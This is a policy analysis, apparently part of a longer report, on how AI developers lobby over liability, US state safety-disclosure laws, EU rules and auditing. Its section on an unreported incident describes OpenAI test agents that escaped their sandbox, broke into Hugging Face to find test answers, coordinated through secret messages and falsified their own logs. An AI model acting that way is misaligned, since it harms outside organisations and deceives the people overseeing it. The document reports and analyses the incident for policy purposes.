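Critics who took part in Colorado's long fight over its AI law claim that industry lobbying there was essentially about avoiding liability (Dayen and Stoller 2026, *Organized Money*). They were on the losing side, so their account isn't neutral evidence, but it fits what happened in Illinois.

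### How long liability would last

Liability can operate without an agency that a hostile president could leave unstaffed. Thousands of judges and juries apply it, and an industry can't offer them all jobs or spend years arguing with them over technical standards. Their decisions are also hard to predict, which is why, as Yandle noted, national firms tend to prefer uniform federal rules. The standard of care can rise as safety methods improve, whereas the acid rain cap became obsolete because it was a fixed number.

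Liability also has well-organised defenders. Trial lawyers often keep a third of what their clients win, so they have the large individual stakes that Olson thought a lobby needs. Their support, the Republican sponsors and the administration's statements give a liability bill a better chance in the next Congress than a tax. Trump might still veto one, because Bessent and Sacks defend existing law and have not endorsed strict liability. Even a compromise might leave ordinary claims intact. A bipartisan federal draft would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

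The danger is that a single statute can remove liability everywhere at once. Starting in 1998, dozens of American cities sued gun manufacturers over the cost of shootings. In 2005 Congress gave the industry broad immunity and ordered courts to dismiss such suits that were pending. That immunity has lasted more than twenty years. It has an exception for unlawful marketing, which families of children killed at Sandy Hook school used to get $73 million from one manufacturer's insurers in 2022. The attorneys general suing OpenAI also rely partly on how it marketed its product, so some of their claims might survive an immunity law with a similar exception.

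Congress originally passed the Price-Anderson Act for ten years, expecting that the nuclear industry would soon have a safety record and ordinary insurance. It has renewed the act repeatedly, most recently in 2024, when it extended the act to 2065. Legislators who offer AI developers temporary liability protection should expect them to ask for an extension too, especially if the developers have made investments that depend on the protection.

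## State laws on disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. These laws are milder than the taxes, licences and liability rules that members of Congress were still drafting when the states enacted them. No official can use them to block a model. OpenAI lobbied against the California law in 2025 but asked the state to strengthen it a year later.

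### What the laws require

The three laws share most of their wording. They cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but put most of the duties on "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

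A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's parameters from theft, and how it manages risks from using the model inside the company. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model, but it can do so on the day of release, so the law doesn't delay the release.

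Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about each model, report incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

The table compares SB 53 with New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
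|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
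| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for the fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

New York's law was tougher when the legislature passed it in June 2025. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that cut both figures by at least 90 per cent. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments also replaced much of the text with California's, but New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline. The state's new office can write further reporting rules and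 charge its running costs to the large developers, which must register and name their main owners.

Illinois copied most of this and became the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits check whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework.

### Which duties were new

Much of what SB 53 requires was already normal practice. The law includes a finding that the major developers had voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed.

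The main change was that developers could now be fined for breaking a published promise. They also had to report incidents and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use (every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule), and they could not punish safety staff who reported serious dangers to the authorities.

But each developer still writes its own promises, and the law gives it a reason to promise less. A company whose framework commits it to stop training when a model passes some danger level risks a fine if it continues, while one that commits only to "consider appropriate measures" risks almost nothing. Developers can also weaken an existing framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute index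 that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That is fair about the frameworks but a little harsh on the law as a whole, since incident reports describe events and the risk summaries describe results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

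### Who supported the bills

The sponsors of SB 53, which developers did not write, were the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. These groups fit Yandle's description of Baptists quite well. Industry still influenced the result. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying weakened the bill, and its author, Scott Wiener, had already given up the audits and shutdown requirement of SB 1047.

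Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. It preferred a federal law, but it argued that without the bill, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. It also asked for additions to the bill, including greater detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules.

OpenAI instead tried to have its existing commitments count as compliance with state law. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, proposed treating a developer as compliant with California's requirements if it signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and already had a federal agreement, so it could have met the state's requirements without doing anything new.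 The letter did not mention SB 53. The final law includes a much narrower version of the idea, allowing the state to accept federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own.

Google and Meta were less visible. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps fund, opposed SB 53, and Meta called the bill a positive step after Newsom signed it.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed a stricter bill by the time Illinois voted in May 2026. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the opposition came from tech trade groups and the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs. Build American AI, an arm of a political fund backed by both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, announced its support only after the House had passed the bill unanimously.

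### An incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models ran in a closed environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs.

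At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. It fell short because of how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it reaches the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it.

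KQED interprets the exception for tests as covering OpenAI's. That is debatable, because the exception is for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Falsified logs look a lot like such deception. It is probably harder to determine whether they materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the law gives little guidance on that. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference.

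The public also knows little about other aspects of developers' compliance. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. Whoever was right, the dispute shows that compliance can depend heavily on wording the developer chose.

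Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Incident reports to the state are confidential, and its first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research could examine it only because OpenAI gave them access, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had handled the incident.

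### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

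That definition closely fits the Hugging Face hack but leaves out much else. It would not clearly cover agents that falsify logs inside OpenAI, or a model that escapes a test and posts something on a public website without breaking into anything. KQED reports that another OpenAI model did roughly the latter, posting to the code-sharing site GitHub. The request, as Constantin describes it, also did not include higher fines or audits.

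In September, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that developers should also have to give prompt written notice to the organisations their models break into. This would inform the victims, but not by itself the state or the public. Lehane supported federal reporting rules for other serious incidents but did not yet define which ones. He also endorsed a California bill on independent safety assessors and another on standards for AI auditors, so OpenAI did not necessarily oppose audits just because the August request left them out. He wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, which is true of 2026 but hard to reconcile with its lobbying in 2025.

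OpenAI had already strengthened its own monitoring and security when it made the request. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said this work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal requirement would make its competitors bear similar costs. Darren Kimura, who heads an AI control systems company that could gain from such a requirement, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it could become a "moat" against newcomers, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. Under the present thresholds, the requirement would do little to keep newcomers out. A start-up that trains smaller models is exempt, and one that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations already has large backers. The requirement would be a heavier burden for established rivals that monitor less than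 OpenAI does.

### How little the fines cost

Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to Transformer. At that rate, California's largest fine, $1 million, equals about 11 minutes of revenue. The $3 million fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals about 34 minutes, and the $30 million in New York's original bill would have equaled less than six hours. For a developer that has only just passed the $500 million threshold, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue, which is noticeable but not ruinous. A token tax of 3 per cent would cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue $1.5 billion a year, or 1,500 times California's largest fine.

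Fines this small do little to discourage concealment. Suppose a developer expects to lose $50 million in business if an incident becomes public, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the truth comes out even if the developer hides it. Hiding the incident then has an expected cost of $10.2 million, of which the fine accounts for only $200,000, so the developer saves almost $40 million in expectation by not reporting. A company might still report out of honesty or fear of whistleblowers, but the fine would have very little influence on its decision.

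The fines understate the laws' full cost, because one failure can involve several violations and developers need staff to write the reports. What developers publish may also help someone sue them. Even so, developers have less to fear from these laws than from licensing or liability, because these laws can't keep a product off the market and developers can estimate the cost in advance.

### Low cost, uniform rules or concern about risk

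Developers fought these laws less hard than SB 1047 because compliance costs little. Transformer likewise takes the endorsements of the Illinois bill as a sign that the companies don't expect compliance to be onerous. But OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, even though it was already cheap to comply with.

A wish for uniform rules explains that opposition better. OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" and, in its letter, asked California to accept what other governments already required. By 2026 New York had adopted much of California's text, and Morrison Foerster expects this to make it easier to comply in several states (*New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Supporting the state laws also became a way to get a single national rule. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that states settle on common safeguards and Congress then adopts them. The August request fits this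 explanation less well, because it would have added duties in California that New York and Illinois don't impose.

OpenAI may have changed its position after its own models attacked another company because it was sincerely concerned about risk, because of an investigation by the attorney general, or because it wanted to look responsible. Its disclosure of the hack does not settle which, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own that SB 53 did not require them to report, which is somewhat better evidence of sincerity.

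A uniform but expensive federal rule would help to distinguish these motives, because a developer that mainly wants uniformity should support it and one that mainly wants low costs should not. OpenAI has proposed federal testing before release without the power to block models, which suggests that it cares more about cost and control than about uniformity alone. If a developer supported a strict rule in a single state that required something it didn't already do, that would be good evidence that it was concerned about risk. Anthropic came close to this in 2025 when it asked for regulators who could update the rules, since it couldn't know what they would require. The amendments that companies send privately to legislators would reveal more about their motives than their public posts, especially if the two differed.

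The evidence so far suggests that developers will support only laws they can afford to comply with, and that a preference for uniform rules and concern about risk influence which of those laws they choose. Several developers have weakened their promises to pause, which is the strongest reason to doubt that concern about risk would lead them to support much costlier laws.

### A first step or a substitute

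Laws like these should be hard to repeal because nobody badly wants them gone. Customers see no charge for them, and the large developers would publish most of the documents anyway. But SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and Congress could still override it. The laws could also become obsolete, as the acid rain cap did, because their threshold of 10²⁶ operations is fixed. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

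Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see SB 53 as a first step whose purpose is to produce evidence for later rules. They want California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build up its capacity to evaluate models. (One contributor has since moved to the state's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI, which shows how small the pool of experts is.)

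The Illinois law supports this view, because Illinois adopted California's text and added audits within ten months. Transformer argues that each stricter state law also raises the minimum that safety campaigners will accept from Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

New York's experience supports the opposite view, since California's weaker law gave Hochul a ready-made replacement for a stronger one. Newsom himself had said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Yet when critics of his veto of SB 1047 pointed to the hack, his office replied that he had signed SB 53. Some people are content with the law as it is, and Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that its restraint leaves developers room to experiment while dangerous behaviour has no agreed definition.

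The legislators behind the three laws do not treat them as enough. In September 2026, they asked the leading developers to agree to slow down until safety research catches up, with independent checks, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The companies would have to consent to such a pact, and none of the three laws could compel it.

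Disclosure laws have therefore led to stronger rules in some places, but slowly. SB 1047 would have required outside audits from 2026, while the first audits under the Illinois law will begin in 2028. A former OpenAI employee similarly told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years.

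## The EU code of practice and technical standards

California's legislators wrote developers' duties into the statute itself, while EU legislators wrote broad duties into their AI Act of 2024 and left the detail to two other groups. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models, and a committee of standards bodies is writing technical standards for high-risk uses such as recruitment and medical devices. If concentrated interests do best where the public isn't watching, as the Superfund votes suggested, companies should have gained more at this second stage than in the Act.

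### Duties for general-purpose models

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information about it to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change that figure without a new law.

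The code of practice narrows disagreement over what the Act requires. A developer might think a week of testing is enough to "assess the risks", for example, while a regulator might expect six months. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show some other way that it complies with the Act, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that regulators may scrutinise such developers more closely. The Commission also promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden", according to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

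### How the code changed

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Developers had better access than most other stakeholders. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes workshops between developers and the experts that other stakeholders could not attend. The group expected developers to do most of the work, but the experts kept control of the text.

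Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version followed on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every developer must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research (first draft) | Four (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation), plus a search for others |
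| Training data collected by someone else | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the collector respected websites' opt-outs (third draft) | Dropped |
| Models that reproduce protected works | Reasonable efforts to prevent repeated copying (third draft) | Proportionate safeguards against infringing copies |
| Safety frameworks and reports | Publish, with redactions (first draft) | Publish summaries, where this helps to assess or reduce risk |

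Developers had complained about the drafts. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the requirements unworkable and said Meta wouldn't sign the code as it stood. Google's Kent Walker called the code a "step in the wrong direction" and objected to its copyright terms and to outside testing. In April the US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

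Developers mainly argued that the code went further than the Act. This seems to have had some effect, because Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* reports that the final text describes itself as helping developers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". On copyright, the final text dropped developers' duty to check other people's data but made their duty on copying firmer.

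They did less well on safety. Qualified outsiders must still test a model with systemic risk before its release, unless it is at least as safe as a model already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after a public search. A developer that dislikes outside testing has no reason to search harder than the code requires. Developers must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. They send their full safety frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office therefore gets more information than California's officials do, though the public may get less than it does in California.

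### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI and that some requirements might expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts would harm innovation and called the copyright provisions "over-reach". Meta refused to sign, and Kaplan wrote that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act.

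Meta's refusal to sign fits its open-weight business, but Mistral signed and also publishes open-weight models. xAI's choice to sign the safety chapter but not the copyright chapter is easier to explain, because the copyright chapter restricts how a developer collects training data and the safety chapter doesn't.

These signatures are weak evidence that developers support the rules. The Act was already law, so developers could only choose between following the code and proving compliance another way. Meta still has to obey the Act, and so does xAI on copyright. OpenAI also used its signature when it asked California to accept the code in place of the state's own requirements.

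### How a European standards committee works

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate but doesn't say how accurate. A company that sells software for sorting job applications could argue with regulators about this for years. But if the company follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then approves them and lists them in the EU's Official Journal.

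For AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, to write the standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has five working groups that draft the texts. Each country's standards body runs its own committee of companies and other members to decide how it will vote. Before a final vote, there is a public enquiry in which people can comment even if they don't belong to a standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. (ETUC is the European trade union confederation.)

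These standards cover high-risk uses, not frontier models as such. They matter to developers that sell systems for those uses or supply models to companies that do. They also show what might happen if standards replace the code, as the Act allows.

A company with offices in many countries can join many national committees. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. EU rules let trade unions and consumer groups join the discussions, but they have no vote.

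### The share of industry members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they belonged to the committee, or whom others described as members. It found 143.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
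| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory adds the first two rows to conclude that industry holds 55 per cent of the places. Its count misses many members, since the Commission put the membership at more than 200. The group sees no reason to expect bias in who reports their membership online, but consultants have an obvious reason to advertise theirs.

In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission cited a survey with the opposite result. According to the survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. The results are on a platform open only to members and some officials, so outsiders can't check who answered.

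Both counts may be roughly right. If consultants count as independent, industry's share in the LinkedIn sample falls from 55 to 38 per cent. Who dominates the committee depends largely on who the 24 consultants work for, and they don't have to disclose their clients.

Neither count is much evidence about frontier developers. Of the five best-known American ones, Corporate Europe Observatory names only Google as having a current employee on JTC 21. Microsoft and IBM had four each. Headcounts also understate how much time and money matter. An officer on one national committee said at most five people actually write the standards. ETUC gets about €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on standards in every field, which would pay for a handful of experts.

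### Missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. It had not approved any when it wrote to the Ombudsman 33 months after the request.

A dispute over quality management delayed work by more than a year. Large American companies wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that a Microsoft employee had edited. It covers risks to the organisation, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. One expert said using the standard would have let companies balance human rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and the committee went through it line by line to see what it could keep.

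In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that assigned a small group to finish the delayed drafts and allowed a draft that did well in the public enquiry to skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A standard could therefore take legal effect with flaws that people had already pointed out.

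### The delay and simplification law

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys.

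The law did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, but it gave developers until 2 December 2026 to watermark the output of systems already on the market, two months less than the Commission had proposed. It also expanded the AI Office's role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. When a developer builds a product on its own model, the office will generally supervise both, so the developer will not have to deal with a different regulator in each country.

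In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission rejected the idea at once, but in November it proposed a delay for high-risk systems that gave the companies most of what they wanted for that category. It offered no delay for general-purpose models.

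Late standards were a real reason for the delay, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* cites them as part of the official reasoning. But they didn't make it inevitable, because the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

American pressure is harder to assess. Days after the Commission's proposal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. That shows what Washington wanted, but not that it influenced the proposal. If trade pressure had been decisive, the Commission would probably have postponed the rules for general-purpose models, which apply mainly to American companies.

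Some parts of the law did not come from industry, such as its ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators added the ban after xAI's chatbot Grok produced such images. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers most of the changes cosmetic and thinks the EU only gained time.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a large developer, the maximum fine would equal a year's payments under a 3 per cent token tax and far exceed any fine in the state laws.

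The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. That is a small team to check the work of companies that employ thousands of engineers.

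OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

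The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One likely reason is that the Act covers models companies put on the European market, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test.

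### The five questions and the test for capture

Developers are likely to accept the EU's rules. They don't pay the EU for each unit of computing, and those that already had safety teams could follow the code at modest cost. A newcomer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations has to build such a team, which creates some barrier to entry. Because the rules also cover foreign and open-weight models offered in Europe, developers can more easily pass the cost on to customers. Developers also helped shape the details, though they didn't write them.

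The Commission's power to recall a model should give developers a reason to resist the Act, since fear of a veto explains most of the resistance to licensing in the United States. But under the Act, developers can sell a model without waiting for approval, and the Commission has to build a case before it can stop sales. Developers probably also thought in 2025 that a recall was unlikely. If the Commission ever orders one, their attitude to the Act may change quickly.

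Of the changes to the code, the dropped copyright check comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Developers opposed the copyright terms, had private access to the drafters and benefited from the change, which is evidence of influence. It doesn't prove capture, because the drafters also had a legal reason to drop the check if it went beyond the Act, and people disagree about whether the public gains from stricter copyright rules for AI.

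The delay for high-risk systems would be closer to capture if companies had stalled the standards to get it. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of slowing JTC 21 to keep the work at international level. The main dispute doesn't fit that suspicion well, because adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged would have been the fastest option. The companies apparently wanted a weaker standard more than a late one, and the Commission rejected the weaker standard. Elected legislators then approved the delay in public, which further weakens the case for capture.

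The Commission's first proposal gave companies with employees on the standards committee a reason to stall. The high-risk rules would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, or in December 2027 at the latest. If the committee had finished in June 2026, those companies could have faced the rules in December 2026, a year earlier. Legislators sensibly replaced this arrangement with fixed dates.

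### Does the industry have to write the standards?

The Commission has responded to complaints about industry influence by arguing that standards need people who know how the products work. It told the Ombudsman that ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI companies from JTC 21 and deprive it of "much needed technical industry expertise". This is a fair point about tests and measurements, because a group with no engineers from the industry could easily require a test that nobody can run.

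The case for relying on technical experts is less convincing when a standard settles a question of values. An engineer can measure how often a recruitment tool rejects qualified women, but has no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

The code of practice shows that companies can contribute their knowledge without controlling the text. Independent experts wrote it in under a year, with developers commenting on each draft, while JTC 21 had produced nothing usable after almost three years. The comparison is partly unfair to JTC 21, because its standards cover far more products and need agreement among dozens of national bodies. Still, giving companies a larger role does not appear to have made work on the standards faster.

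### Will the rules adapt or erode?

Europe's rules are easier to update than the acid rain cap was. The code provides for a review at least every two years, the Commission can move the computing threshold, and a committee can revise a standard without a vote in Parliament. Companies can also use this flexibility to weaken a rule without asking legislators to repeal it, and weakening a safety test attracts much less attention than repealing a law.

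Outsiders can't easily follow a standards committee's work. In an April 2026 letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman raised the lack of public access to JTC 21's minutes and membership. About a third of CEN's standards and four-fifths of CENELEC's are direct copies of international ones, and European consumer groups and unions have no automatic right to attend the international meetings.

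As safeguards, the Commission reviews a standard before giving it legal effect, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object afterwards. Because of these checks, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration in November 2026, but suggested ways to make the process more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In October 2026, the Commission proposed a new law on standards with stronger transparency and inclusiveness requirements, which Adach (2026) welcomes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

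The standards will probably survive in name, because companies that have redesigned their products around them won't want to start again, but their content is less secure. The code looks safer for now, since journalists and campaigners could compare each draft with the last and knew who was writing it. But it binds only the companies that sign. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into, among other things, how the Commission decides whether to give the code "general validity" across the EU, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* reports. General validity would extend the code to Meta and give every developer more reason to lobby over the first revision, due by mid-2027.

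## Independent audits of AI developers

The EU's code of practice requires outsiders to test the riskiest models, but each developer finds and hires its own testers. Most American proposals for audits work the same way. An auditor hired by the company it checks has a reason to please that company, and experience in other industries shows how much damage this can do and which remedies help.

### What an audit examines

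An AI audit can check a company's procedures or its models. Illinois requires a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety framework. If the developer promised in its framework to test for bioweapons skills before each release, the auditor looks for records of the test. The developer passes even if the test was too easy, unless it had promised a harder one.

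An evaluation assesses whether the model is dangerous. The evaluator might spend weeks trying to get a model to plan a cyberattack, or check whether the developer's evidence supports its claim that the risk is low. Accountants could learn to do most compliance audits, but few people can do evaluations well. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

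Developers already let some outsiders review their safety work. The best known is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do by themselves. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would carry out sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but did not accept every argument for that conclusion. In 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found new weaknesses.

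METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it accepts free access to models and computing credits, and it depends on developers to invite it back. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required approval of its public report. Its later investigation of the Hugging Face hack was also subject to limits. These terms may have been reasonable, since METR saw confidential information, but a company that can set them has some control over what the public learns.

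### Why an auditor might look away

An evaluator might have five developers as clients, each worth $10 million in future profit. If it wrote a damning report on one of them, it would lose that client. If it wrote a false clean report and was caught, it would lose its licence and all five clients, worth $50 million. Honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of being caught was above 20 per cent. With 100 equal clients the threshold would be 1 per cent, and with one client, lying would be more profitable unless discovery was certain.

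By this reasoning, frontier AI is a bad industry for auditors, because it has so few large developers that an auditor can't risk offending many of them.

If a regulator assigns evaluators at random and pays them from a common fund, an evaluator doesn't lose business by writing a damning report, and even a small chance of being caught in a dishonest one makes honest reporting more profitable. Licensing evaluators helps only if the licensing body is willing to revoke licences. If developers run that body, they could refuse licences to evaluators they find too strict.

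An honest evaluator can still fail if the developer shows it last year's model or gives it two days for work that takes a month. If only the developer reads the report, nobody else can act on it or notice if it is poor.

### The experiment in Gujarat

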